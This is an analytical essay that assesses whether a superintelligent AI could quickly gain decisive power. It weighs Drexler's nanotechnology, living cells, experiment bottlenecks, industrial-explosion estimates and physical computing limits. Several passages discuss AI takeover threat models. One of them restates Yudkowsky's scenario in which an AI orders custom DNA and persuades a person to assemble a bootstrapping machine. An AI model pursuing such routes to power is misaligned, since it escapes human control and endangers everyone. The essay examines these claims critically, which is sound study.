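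Drexler himself separated the two. In the passage that Hanson quoted on Overcoming Bias, he set aside "the time-bound consequences of human actions". Whether an AI obtains a machine depends on what the AI does and how people respond, so it belongs with the consequences of actions.

The phrase "at least that decisive" depends on the same condition. A superintelligence that could have nanotechnology would presumably pass it over only for something at least as good. Similarly, someone who can afford a Rolls-Royce and buys another car probably likes the other car at least as much, but we can't infer this about a buyer who could never have afforded the Rolls-Royce. If nanotechnology is out of reach, the AI's best remaining option might be nearly as powerful or far weaker, and Drexler's calculations don't help determine which.

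Later designers often improve on a first sketch. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a robot arm in *Nanosystems* that would have taken millions of atoms, and a later atom-by-atom design for such an arm that took only 2,596. If the smaller arm works, it raises the bound on what is possible. It may also be easier to make, but nobody has built either arm.

Specific figures need the same care. Yudkowsky and Soares describe microscopic factories that would double in number every hour. The kilogram factory in *Nanosystems* would also copy itself in an hour, but that calculation assumes a supply of prepared chemicals and does not carry over to a microscopic machine that has to find its own. By 2006 Drexler was calling tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient. Some organisms do copy themselves in under an hour, as the supplement points out, but only with plenty of food. Yudkowsky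 and Soares cite Freitas's growth figures for how fast the microscopic factories could spread, but concede in a footnote that these are only a "middling estimate".

Assuming that an AI has enormous power is cautious when the purpose is to design a safe one. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky advised designers to suppose that their AI could do practically anything. If an AI would hurt people given unlimited power, its design is wrong, however weak the real system turns out to be. Dam builders similarly plan for a flood much worse than any on record without predicting that it will happen. Under Yudkowsky's own rule from 2001, people cannot simply reuse the assumption of enormous power to predict what an AI will do.

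### Whether living cells are enough

Some defenders of the argument would rely on living cells instead of Drexler's machines, because cells are known to work without any simulation. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide, and many strains double in number in ten to twenty hours. Ribosomes can also indirectly build things other than protein. When cells make bone, for example, some of the proteins their ribosomes produce prepare calcium and phosphorus and guide them into hard crystal. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a designer who used ribosomes more cleverly than we do could go much further.

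They also explain why evolution would not already have produced such machines. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage takes about 770 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Five genes that help only in combination, each carried by a tenth of the population, occur together in one individual in 100,000, which is too rare for selection to favour them. So evolution seldom makes several changes at once, as an engineer can. One of the giraffe's throat nerves still runs down the neck, around the main artery near the heart and back up, about 15 feet in all, because a shorter route would need several changes that are useless separately.

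In the comments on *For FAI*, a biologist accepted cells as evidence but drew nearly the opposite lesson. Cells string together a few dozen standard parts, do it in water, make errors at every stage and use much of their energy on repair. The biologist thought that molecular machines would probably face similar limits, and said that about 10 per cent of large proteins contain a wrong amino acid. That agrees with the ribosome's error rate of about one in 10,000 per amino acid, which gives a protein of 1,000 amino acids a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one mistake.

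Another commenter replied that the same reasoning, applied to birds, would rule out jets. The biologist answered that jets, unlike birds, depend on concentrated fuel and factories. This seems to me the most useful exchange in the discussion, because it shows what machines give up to outdo nature. A jet carries far more than a bird, but it can't gather its own fuel or make another jet. A small machine with the strength of an industrial product and the independence of a living thing would have no precedent in biology or engineering, and the nearest thing we know of is an entire industrial economy.

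Copying speed is also weak evidence of power. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes and weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so with unlimited food a single cell would have descendants as heavy as the Earth in about 44 hours. But the food runs out, and other organisms eat the bacteria. One commenter quoted a physics professor who often said that we already have grey goo and call it bacteria. The commenter who had brought up *E. coli* objected that he meant industrial machinery under somebody's control, with electricity and purified materials, which would look more like a mine than a swarm. That is a fairer picture, but such machinery would get its power largely from its supply lines and whoever directs the work, and bacteria are no evidence about either.

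Cells prove that general-purpose molecular factories are possible and can copy themselves, but they do not prove that someone who could program them at will would have decisive power over everyone else, because no organism has ever used them that way. Genetic engineers have come closest. They changed medicine by making bacteria produce insulin, but they still depend on the rest of the economy for everything else.

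### Does a named technology weaken the case?

*For FAI*, a post by a materials researcher, treated superintelligence as believable and nanotechnology as much less so. Its main complaint was that combining them made people worried about AI look like cranks to physicists. Two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. If superintelligence has a probability of 0.5, and nanotechnology has a probability of 0.3 once superintelligence exists, a story that contains both has a probability of 0.15. Yet the extra detail can make the story feel more likely, which is why the post called it "burdensome". The post also argued that nanotechnology was unnecessary to the story, since a superintelligence could take control by methods that ambitious human leaders already use.

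One commenter answered that nanotechnology was only an example, and that the claim is that an AI would invent some powerful technology or find a new use for an existing one. This broader claim is at least as likely to be true as the claim about nanotechnology alone. There might be a dozen candidate technologies, so at least one would probably succeed. If each had an independent 0.2 chance of working, for example, the probability that at least one works would be 0.93.

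But the routes, like the candidate parts that share a hidden fault, are not independent, because most of them rely on step 3. If there is an even chance that all twelve need laboratory work that the AI cannot get done, the probability falls to 0.47, and adding more routes can never raise it above 0.5. Routes that use existing technology avoid this problem, though they give less reason to expect an overwhelming advantage.

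Defenders of the reply also tend to overlook that if nanotechnology is only an illustration, Drexler's calculations don't support the argument, just as objections to his chemistry don't weaken it. A writer who cites *Nanosystems* as evidence of how much power is available has to answer Smalley's and Jones's objections, and can't dismiss them by saying that another technology would do.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, avoids the problem by listing nanotechnology alongside bioweapons, drone swarms and technologies that nobody has yet thought of. It also covers the danger that people who control a superintelligence might use it to seize power. In that case they would hold the power in step 5, whatever the AI was trying to do.

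Yudkowsky and Soares's second qualification takes the argument even further from Drexler. If a superintelligence could win without a great technological lead, it would need only enough technology to overcome human opposition, which may be far less advanced than anything in *Nanosystems*. That makes the conclusion easier to reach, but the evidence for it would have to come from how AI systems fare against people and institutions trying to stop them, not from calculations about gears or tool tips.

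## From possible to how soon: adding time, labour and experiments

How much power an AI could gain from a new technology depends on how soon the AI could obtain it. As Hanson pointed out, showing that a design is consistent with known physics doesn't establish when it could be built. Estimating a date also requires estimates of labour, equipment and experiments. In the five-step argument about superintelligent power, the date depends on the claim that the remaining work is mostly thinking. If that is true, an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people might need only weeks. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, faster thinking alone can save at most the other half.

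### Epoch AI's three steps

In July 2026, researchers at Epoch AI proposed a way to include development time in exploratory engineering. They were responding to predictions such as Ajeya Cotra's expectation that molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft will arrive a year or two after AI systems begin inventing technology on a large scale. They thought people had studied closely how capable AI might become but had largely neglected how hard each technology would be to develop.

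In their procedure, an analyst first defines one technology concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. The analyst then states assumptions about the AI workers, such as how many there are, how fast they run and what robots they control. For instance, the analyst might assume that each worker can replace a person who works remotely and needs one high-end AI chip. Finally, the analyst estimates how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need, and can change the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

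Epoch's researchers answered three objections. One was that people had already done this work. They replied that most earlier work measures something else. Economists ask how AI would affect total output, but we could know that output had grown a hundredfold and still not know whether anyone had reached another star. Other writers point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but is little evidence about factories. Exploratory engineers come closest, but they seldom make explicit assumptions about AI labour. Epoch knew of only one public analysis that did, an estimate of solar power by Damon Binder.

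They answered the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Clarke's satellites, and said it is easier to show a plausible route to a technology than to say when it will exist. This defends the first two steps better than the last, because Tsiolkovsky and Clarke did not estimate how long a given workforce would take to build their machines, so their success is no evidence that such estimates are reliable.

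The remaining objection was that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch responds by considering a lower bound of a billion AI systems, each at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If an analyst could show that these systems would build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they probably couldn't, smarter systems still might, but the analysis would identify the abilities that people should be debating.

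### Probes to other galaxies

Epoch called the calculation in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) a striking example of the engineering half of its proposal. The paper examines how hard it would be for a civilisation to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach. If this is easy, the absence of any sign of aliens is more puzzling, because they could have come from millions of galaxies instead of just our own.

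The calculation assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. To choose a mass for the replicator, the part that copies itself, Armstrong and Sandberg looked at known and proposed examples. Freitas had designed a 500-tonne replicator in 1980, and the smallest acorn, which grows into a tree, weighs a gram. They settled on 30 grams, including the AI that controls it.

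Each probe would also carry a rocket to slow it down on arrival. With a fusion rocket whose exhaust moves at 8.4 per cent of the speed of light, stopping from 80 per cent of light speed takes a mass ratio of about 450,000. A 30-gram payload therefore needs a probe of nearly 14 tonnes, rounded up to 15. Launching two probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules.

That energy would come from a swarm of mirrors and generators around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. A third of the sunlight they catch becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power throws material into space. Half of that material can be made into new collectors, and it takes five years to process it and put it in place. New collectors supply more power, so the work speeds up. Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, most of it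 in the last four years. If half the energy were lost in launching, the fusion probes would use about six hours of the swarm's output.

The 31 years follow roughly from the growth rate. On these figures, a square kilometre of collectors lifts enough metal in five years to make about 670 more square kilometres. The full swarm covers 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. Starting from one square kilometre, reaching that size takes about six five-year rounds, or 30 years, since 670⁶ is about 9 × 10¹⁶.

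Armstrong and Sandberg named the rockets and the dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of the design. If the fusion exhaust were 20 per cent slower, each probe would weigh 26 times as much, and the launch would take about a week instead of six hours. Dust could be a bigger problem. For the fastest probes, which travel at 99 per cent of light speed, they calculated that 31 launches would get one probe to the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dangerous dust, it would take about 700 trillion launches, which would put those galaxies practically out of reach.

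The calculation leaves out the time needed to develop the technology. Armstrong and Sandberg expected AI and self-replicating machines to be plausible within "the next few millennia", and the 31 years begin only when fully automated mining equipment is working on Mercury. They wrote that it is much easier to see that a machine is compatible with known physics than to estimate "when, how and if" anyone could build it. The calculation also does not separately count the mines, launchers and factories, which must multiply as fast as the collectors.

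This hardly matters for their conclusion about aliens. If each square kilometre of collectors could lift only a hundredth as much metal, dismantling Mercury would take a century or more, which is still tiny compared with the age of the universe. But an error of that size would ruin a forecast for this century, so 31 years is not a safe figure to use in one.

The astronomer David Kipping avoids the difficulty by not describing a machine. In his newer model, reported in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the spread of probes depends on how often galaxies start sending them, how fast they travel and when the first ones appear. He left out the mechanism because ideas about advanced technology "often age poorly", citing the canals that astronomers once thought they saw on Mars. The date when probes first appear is therefore an input to his model rather than a result.

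### Solar power built by robots

Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast a power system could reproduce itself on Earth. His estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* uses the energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

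Present solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. Binder designed a system to last one year. The panel is a plastic film that robots roll out and staple to the ground, with two very thin layers of a light-absorbing material called perovskite inside. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in a little over a day.

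Most of the energy goes into delivering power to where people or machines use it, day and night. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. If every joule went into building more of the same system, the system would double in about a week. Factories also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing economy they have little time to make up for it, which raises the doubling time to 13 days. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises it to 16 days. Across four designs, with and without batteries and long lines, Binder's estimates of the doubling time ranged from about ten days to a month, even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

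This agrees with a cruder calculation, in which he assumed factories that use as much capital as today's. The system then doubled in 32 days, before he added any delays. An error in his designs for lighter factories would therefore change the doubling time by a factor of two or three, and it would still be a matter of weeks.

Other inputs are less secure. Binder assumes abundant robot labour and "decades of engineering advances", but does not say how long an AI would need to make those advances. Nobody has deployed perovskite cells of this type on a large scale. A battery catalyst must last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times present world power use, though he suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without caesium.

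His payback time sets an upper limit on how fast an economy that relied on this power system could grow. Actual growth could be slower, because other industries may be slower. In his model of present American industry, with robots doing all the work, output could double every seven months at best. Free energy would cut that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives a rounder figure of one doubling about every year without further breakthroughs. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but says that robots and computer chips might, and that they are harder to analyse from first principles.

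*The Industrial Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, reaches similar speeds by a different method. It also gives about a year for robot factories to copy themselves with present physical technology, and predicts that tiny machines will eventually do so in days or weeks. The figure for tiny machines comes from comparisons with living things and from experience curves, which track how costs fall as output grows. Binder's result for solar film is easier to check because it depends on specific quantities, such as the weight of a cable, that a critic can dispute. He also found that nanotechnology would not make such a system much faster if it still had to store power overnight and send it across the country.

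Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the EA Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The analyses also leave most of Epoch's last step undone. Binder estimates how fast the system would multiply once it worked, and Armstrong and Sandberg do the same for their collectors. Estimating when the first system would work requires an estimate of how much research it needs.

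### A model of the delay

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain the basic problem with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding to and from a shop on a horse and one hour choosing what to buy. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip from three hours to one hour and twelve minutes. Because choosing still takes an hour, the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

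A research programme works in the same way. Let E be the time that people would spend waiting for experiments and C the time they would spend thinking. If AI makes the experimental part r times faster and the thinking s times faster, the programme takes

T = E/r + C/s

Suppose a programme would take people 30 years, with 6 years of experiments and 24 of thinking. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would do the thinking in 21 hours. If the experiments take as long as before, the programme still needs 6 years. If they take a hundredth of the time, it needs about three weeks.

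| Experimental speed-up (r) | Total if thinking is 100 times faster | Total if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 3.2 years | 3 years |
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 3.6 months | 23 days |
| 1,000 | 3 months | 3 days |

If experiments are not sped up, making the AI think 10,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster saves only three months out of six years. Disagreement about how fast AI will think therefore matters much less than disagreement about r, unless r is already large.

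Some well-known forecasts need only a modest r. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with larger gains in mathematics and computational biology than in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A tenfold speed-up would finish the 30-year programme in three years, and r = 2 is enough for that. Yudkowsky's 2008 sketch, in which an AI gets nanotechnology in about a week, would need r above 300.

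The model assumes that nobody thinks while an experiment runs, which overstates how long people would take. It also uses one value of r for the whole programme, though some experiments are much easier to shorten than others. If one of the six years were spent on a test that nobody could speed up, the programme would take at least a year however large r was for the rest. The model has no term for building equipment, so the years it takes to build a new kind of laboratory have to be included in E.

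It helps to divide E into rounds, where the result of each round determines what to try next. Six years is about 313 week-long rounds. At r = 100, they have to fit into 22 days, which is enough time for three rounds if each still takes a week, or seven if each takes three days.

An AI with many laboratories could replace some rounds of experiments by testing every possibility at once, but the number of tests grows quickly with each round. If each of five rounds had ten possible outcomes that called for different next steps, covering them all could take up to 100,000 tests. Running that many is possible when each test uses a drop of liquid in a tray, but not when each requires a new factory.

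### How few experiments would be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments will limit how fast an AI can act, but expect the limit to be much weaker than most people think. Their reasons are all ways to raise r. Past observations may already contain the answer, so a better thinker can skip the test. A tester can run many quick, unreliable tests at the same time instead of one slow, reliable one, or combine several experiments and untangle the results afterwards. Instead of sending a laboratory many orders, an AI might send one, for a bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to try. Or it could build a device that works whichever theory is right, as GPS engineers did when they designed a satellite clock to run with or without Einstein's correction.

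Their historical examples support a moderate value of r better than a large one. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, after methods improved. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But the researchers needed more than a decade to develop and build better equipment, and the project was only about 15 per cent faster than planned.

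They also argue that nobody had to wait eight years for an eclipse to confirm Einstein's general theory of relativity, because it already explained an oddity in the orbit of Mercury. The eight years only make sense if we count from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the Sun bends starlight and got half the right figure. He corrected it in 1915 without any measurement of starlight, which is an impressive case of thinking replacing an experiment. But his first calculation was wrong despite being careful, and much of the experimental work was already done, because astronomers had spent centuries recording the positions of the planets.

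*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post in the same online debate, argues that the work would take many rounds of trial. The post accepts that a superintelligence could learn much more from the same data, but not from data that don't exist. Electronics engineers can often design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have tested every component on it, but nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. The post argues that simulation could not fill this gap, a worry also raised in *For FAI*. It adds that an AI could not easily hide the work inside unrelated research, because it would need measurements of the nanomachines themselves.

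The author concludes that people could choose to delay such machines by years. This would give them time to study and correct powerful AI systems, as long as robots and automated factories were not yet good enough to run the laboratories. The author expects this to become less true over several decades. The author does not claim that an AI would need nanotechnology to do great harm.

One reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, was that the same reasoning in 2008 would have led people to say that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. An ordinary AI program, AlphaFold 2, later predicted the structures of most natural proteins. Yudkowsky had claimed only that a superintelligence could do this for specially chosen proteins, the easier task that Drexler had proposed in 1981. His 2008 route to nanotechnology depends on that ability. The AI would email DNA sequences to a company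 that makes them to order, and persuade someone to mix the resulting proteins in a beaker. Some such companies promised delivery in 72 hours at the time. The mixture would form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as patterns of sound, and builds a better one.

Only two such deliveries fit in a week, so the first designs would have to work almost immediately. Once they did, the AI could run later rounds in the beaker without waiting for a courier. In each round, it could send instructions by sound, but it would also need instruments to find out what the molecules did and learn from any failures.

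AlphaFold is strong evidence against the claim that a molecular problem is unsolvable because it is complicated. It is weaker evidence that thinking can replace measurement, since the program learned from decades of laboratory results. Commenters on the post added that AlphaFold is still unreliable for some parts of proteins, and that predicting a protein's shape is easier than predicting what it will do. Some also doubted how much an AI could learn from published nanoscale experiments, which come from many laboratories with different equipment and often fit several explanations.

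Suppose a team of excellent human scientists had a billion years to think, a large but fixed amount of computing for simulations, and no useful new experiments. If they could design a molecular factory that worked, then a fast enough AI might too, and r would hardly matter. People who think the team would fail must believe that our measurements so far lack the necessary facts. It is hard to be confident either way, because designing parts that tolerate large errors in the physical models, like Drexler's stiff solids, takes fewer facts, but designing the reactions to make those parts takes more.

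Recent laboratory work gives some idea of r for proteins. Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in 2025 that its AI had designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets, and that one round of tests had found at least one that worked for half of the targets. About 16 per cent of the designs bound their target, which the company called an improvement of more than a hundredfold on earlier computer methods. But needing a hundredth as many candidates does not cut the time a hundredfold, because design and testing still took nearly two weeks and the other half of the targets would need another round.

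OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks took nearly the opposite approach in a project they announced in February 2026. An AI model proposed experiments to a robotic laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut production costs by 40 per cent. The AI made good use of a laboratory that could run thousands of experiments at once, rather than reducing the number needed.

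These are companies' reports about their own products, and they concern proteins, which chemists already know how to make and measure. They make it easy to believe that r is well above 1 for protein work. Someone building hard molecular machines with a scanning probe would start with a tool that takes minutes to place each atom, and would have no comparable body of past results to learn from.

### Whether each step would pay

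In his 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated the remaining time from past progress. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no visible acceleration, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a constant rate, his figures give a slightly lower range of about 60 to 240 years.

Hanson compared Drexler's picture of a sudden arrival to hikers expecting a helicopter to lift them to a distant valley. Drexler had argued that a finished nanotechnology could make things quickly, but Hanson saw no argument that people would reach it quickly, and wrote that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance." He noted that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but this hardly means that the first country to industrialise could have conquered everyone else.

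A reader objected that Hanson's estimate assumed human minds would do the work. In the delay model, if a fifth of Hanson's remaining 60 to 240 years is spent waiting for experiments, as in the 30-year programme, an AI with instant thought and ordinary laboratories would still need 12 to 48 years. With r = 10, it would need one to five. Hanson's percentages are guesses, and he asked experts for better ones, but these figures show that his long estimate and a short AI forecast can both be right.

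The time also depends on whether anyone will fund development through the "product desert", when there is little to sell. Szabo's exploratory business plans addressed this with projected cash flows. He was not seeking investors, although people often assumed he was. His plan for Mars assumes that the planet has gold ores as rich as those of prehistoric Earth, so it assesses whether mining them could be profitable if they exist.

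An example with invented figures shows why the time before a programme earns revenue matters. Suppose a molecular factory costs a billion dollars a year for 30 years and earns nothing until it is finished. Investors who could get 7 per cent a year elsewhere would want it to be worth about 94 billion dollars on completion. If sales of a simpler product covered the programme's costs from the eleventh year, the figure would be about 53 billion. If AI allowed the programme to spend the same 30 billion evenly over six years, with no earlier product, the figure would be about 36 billion.

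A faster programme therefore makes more projects worth paying for, which could shorten the time further. This works only if AI leaves the total cost about the same. A programme that raised r by building a hundred laboratories instead of one could be faster but too expensive to attract investors. Governments sometimes pay for such projects anyway, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. An AI seeking power might not care about a 7 per cent return either, but it would still have to get the laboratories from somebody.

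## Applying the method to minds: computing limits and formal agents

The argument about superintelligent power and the estimates of its timing rest on assumptions about the AI's abilities, such as that it thinks 10,000 times faster than people or is a better engineer than Drexler. Some writers have applied exploratory engineering to the mind itself, asking how much computing physics allows and how an agent that follows an exactly specified rule would behave.

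### Signals, switches and erased bits

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the physical limits on very large computers, reports that a neuron needs about a thousandth of a second for one cycle of activity and that its signals travel at around 100 metres per second. Ordinary chips of the time already switched in about a billionth of a second, a million times faster. Light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster than a nerve signal.

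Fast parts have to sit close together, or they spend most of their time waiting for signals. A signal crosses a human brain in about one neural cycle. The brain as a whole takes a few tenths of a second to act, so Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be spread over about 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second. If it ran a million times faster, the limit would shrink to 30 metres. Drexler's electronic copy of a brain would be the size of a coffee mug, well within that limit.

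Heat sets another limit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 what it costs to erase a bit, and Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, explains the reasoning. At the smallest scale, physics is reversible, so two different states of a closed system never merge into one. A computer that resets a bit to 0, whatever the bit held before, turns two possible states into one. The lost difference has to go somewhere, and it normally ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. This gives off heat of at least

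E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which could pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The limit applies to every machine that erases bits at that temperature, whatever its parts, so it sets an upper bound, as conservation of energy does for rockets. It can also show that a claim is implausible. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collects published estimates of the brain's computing capacity, ranging from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second. The highest treats protein tubes inside neurons as computing elements that switch every nanosecond. If each of those operations erased one bit, the brain would need 29 million watts. Either neurons don't compute that way, or they erase almost no bits, which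 would be very surprising in warm, wet tissue.

Merkle, who co-designed the germanium tool, estimated from the energy used by nerve impulses that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Since the brain runs on 20 watts, each operation uses about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 3.5 million times Landauer's minimum. Chips are also far from the limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, uses about 10⁻¹¹ joules for each calculation at ordinary precision, though that calculation is much more elaborate than one step in Merkle's estimate.

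Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation without erasing anything, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Frank and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built several processors in the late 1990s that came close to working this way. A power budget of twenty watts therefore limits how fast a machine can erase information, but does not directly limit how fast it can compute.

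Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derived a limit that also applies to reversible computers. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If a one-kilogram computer could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In a volume of one litre, it could hold about 10³¹ bits.

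The memory of Lloyd's laptop would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts to flow through it, roughly the Sun's total output. Lloyd gave no design and warned that nobody may ever reach the limit. For a kilogram of ordinary solid matter, he estimated about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, assuming each atomic nucleus stores a bit that changes 10¹⁵ times a second. This figure is far more believable, but without a design it is still not a lower bound on what can be built.

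### Zeus

One of the designs Sandberg sketched, which he named Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius and 1.8 times as heavy as the Earth. Its processors, each 0.3 millimetres across, form a layer 1,350 metres thick on the surface, and communication links fill almost all the space underneath. Sandberg used Drexler's estimate of about ten atoms per bit for the memory. The machine sits in space at four degrees above absolute zero, a temperature at which erasing a bit takes little energy.

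Sandberg put the number of processors at 5 × 10³⁷ and their combined speed at up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second. But a layer of that thickness has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ processors of that size, so the combined speed should be about 5 × 10⁴⁰. He expected each processor to be a cluster of many smaller ones, which could multiply the total by up to a trillion. The error doesn't change the general conclusion that physics permits computers vastly more powerful than a brain, but a factor of a billion would matter to anyone using the figure.

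Zeus also depends heavily on reversible computing. At 4 kelvin its surface can radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts, enough for 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second. Even at the corrected speed, no more than one operation in 200 million could erase a bit. A signal takes 0.06 seconds to cross the sphere, long enough for each processor to take 60 billion steps. Sandberg thought a large mind could cope with such delays as the brain does, by leaving most of the work to fast local systems and having slower ones supervise them.

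### Why more computing need not mean more ability

Sandberg set aside limits from software and mathematics, though he wrote that these might be harder barriers than physics. The omission matters because a limit on the number of operations does not determine what a mind can do with them.

An upper bound on computing can make a machine look too weak for a problem that a better method would solve. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion, a program that reads from the top needs about 500 million comparisons on average, while one that repeatedly halves the list needs at most 30. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that the entire universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far. Drexler counted about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids, far too many for anything to have checked them all. Chemists can still design proteins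 because they don't need to check every sequence.

A lower bound on computing power is equally weak evidence of ability. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that tries every line of play needs 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A computer a million times faster would let it look fewer than four moves further. If most valuable problems are like this, even Zeus might be less capable than expected.

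*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents both this pessimistic view and the opposite one, that large gains in thinking need not become exponentially harder. The evidence for the opposite view is human evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky admits that this argument is badly oversimplified.

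To show what is missing, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium atoms well enough to calculate that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers of uranium, and it did. Yudkowsky thinks that we have no comparable grasp of the possible ways of thinking, or of how much more computing would improve any of them. Counting operations does not provide what Sandberg asks for in a 2010 paper that Yudkowsky quotes: an understanding of superhuman minds or "at least a way to bound their capacities and growth rates".

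### Copying a brain

Engineers could avoid this problem by copying a mind that already works. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model that behaves as the original would. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap for it after an Oxford workshop whose participants included Freitas, Merkle and Hanson.

Machines would first cut a preserved brain into thin slices and photograph them at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would trace the neurons through the images, find their connections and estimate the strength of each. A computer would then simulate how all these parts change from moment to moment, along with a body and its surroundings. The engineers would need to know how each part responds to its neighbours, but not how the parts together produce thought.

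Brain emulation is the closest thing to a Drexler-style lower bound on minds. If an emulation of a good engineer's brain worked and ran a thousand times faster than the original, the best possible machine mind would be at least as capable as that engineer working at that speed. The emulation could also be copied onto as many computers as were available to run it. The bound doesn't cover kinds of thinking that no person can do.

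How much computing the copy needs depends on how much detail it must include, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation, meaning that events at one scale can be modelled without following everything at smaller scales. For example, programmers can imitate an old computer by copying its logic, without calculating the currents in its wires. Turbulent water has no scale that can be modelled this way. If the brain has none either, emulation is infeasible. Most workshop participants expected the brain to have one, somewhere between the firing of whole neurons and the chemistry inside them.

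The table lists the roadmap's figures for running a human brain in real time, along with the minimum power that Landauer's limit allows at room temperature if each operation erases one bit. An ordinary arithmetic operation would erase dozens of bits.

| What the model follows | Operations per second | Least power |
|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 0.003 watts |
| Electrical activity in parts of each neuron | 10²² | 29 watts |
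| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 29 kilowatts |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²² watts |

The last figure is about 170,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A brain runs on 20 watts because it doesn't have to calculate what its molecules do. It shows that thinking can take little power, but not that simulating a brain molecule by molecule can.

The computing needed for the three levels that most participants favoured varies by a factor of ten million, so any date for emulation is very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a million dollars would buy enough computing for the least demanding level by 2019 if they followed trends in supercomputers, or by 2042 if they followed trends in ordinary computers. The American supercomputer Frontier officially passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, but it cost about 600 million dollars.

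They dealt with the uncertainty by adopting a rule from Szabo, whose 1994 essay explained theoretical applied science to the Extropians. By 2007 he wanted designers of a theoretical technology to provide a "falsifiable design", which required more than sound physics and generous margins. They should also list every assumption that no laboratory has tested and propose experiments to reduce the doubts. Without that, he wrote, nobody should rely on the design for an important decision.

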